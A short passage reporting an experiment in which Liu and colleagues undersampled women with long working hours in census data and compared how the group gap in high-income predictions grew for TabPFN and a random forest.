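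Pretraining also did not make up for people missing from the labelled rows. Liu and colleagues removed 70 percent of the women with long working hours from the census data and gave each method a sample of 500 people. The average gap between groups in TabPFN's rate of high-income predictions rose from 0.16 with an unbiased sample of the same size to 0.23 with the biased one. The random forest's gap rose from 0.12 to 0.16, and both methods were 81 percent accurate on the biased data.
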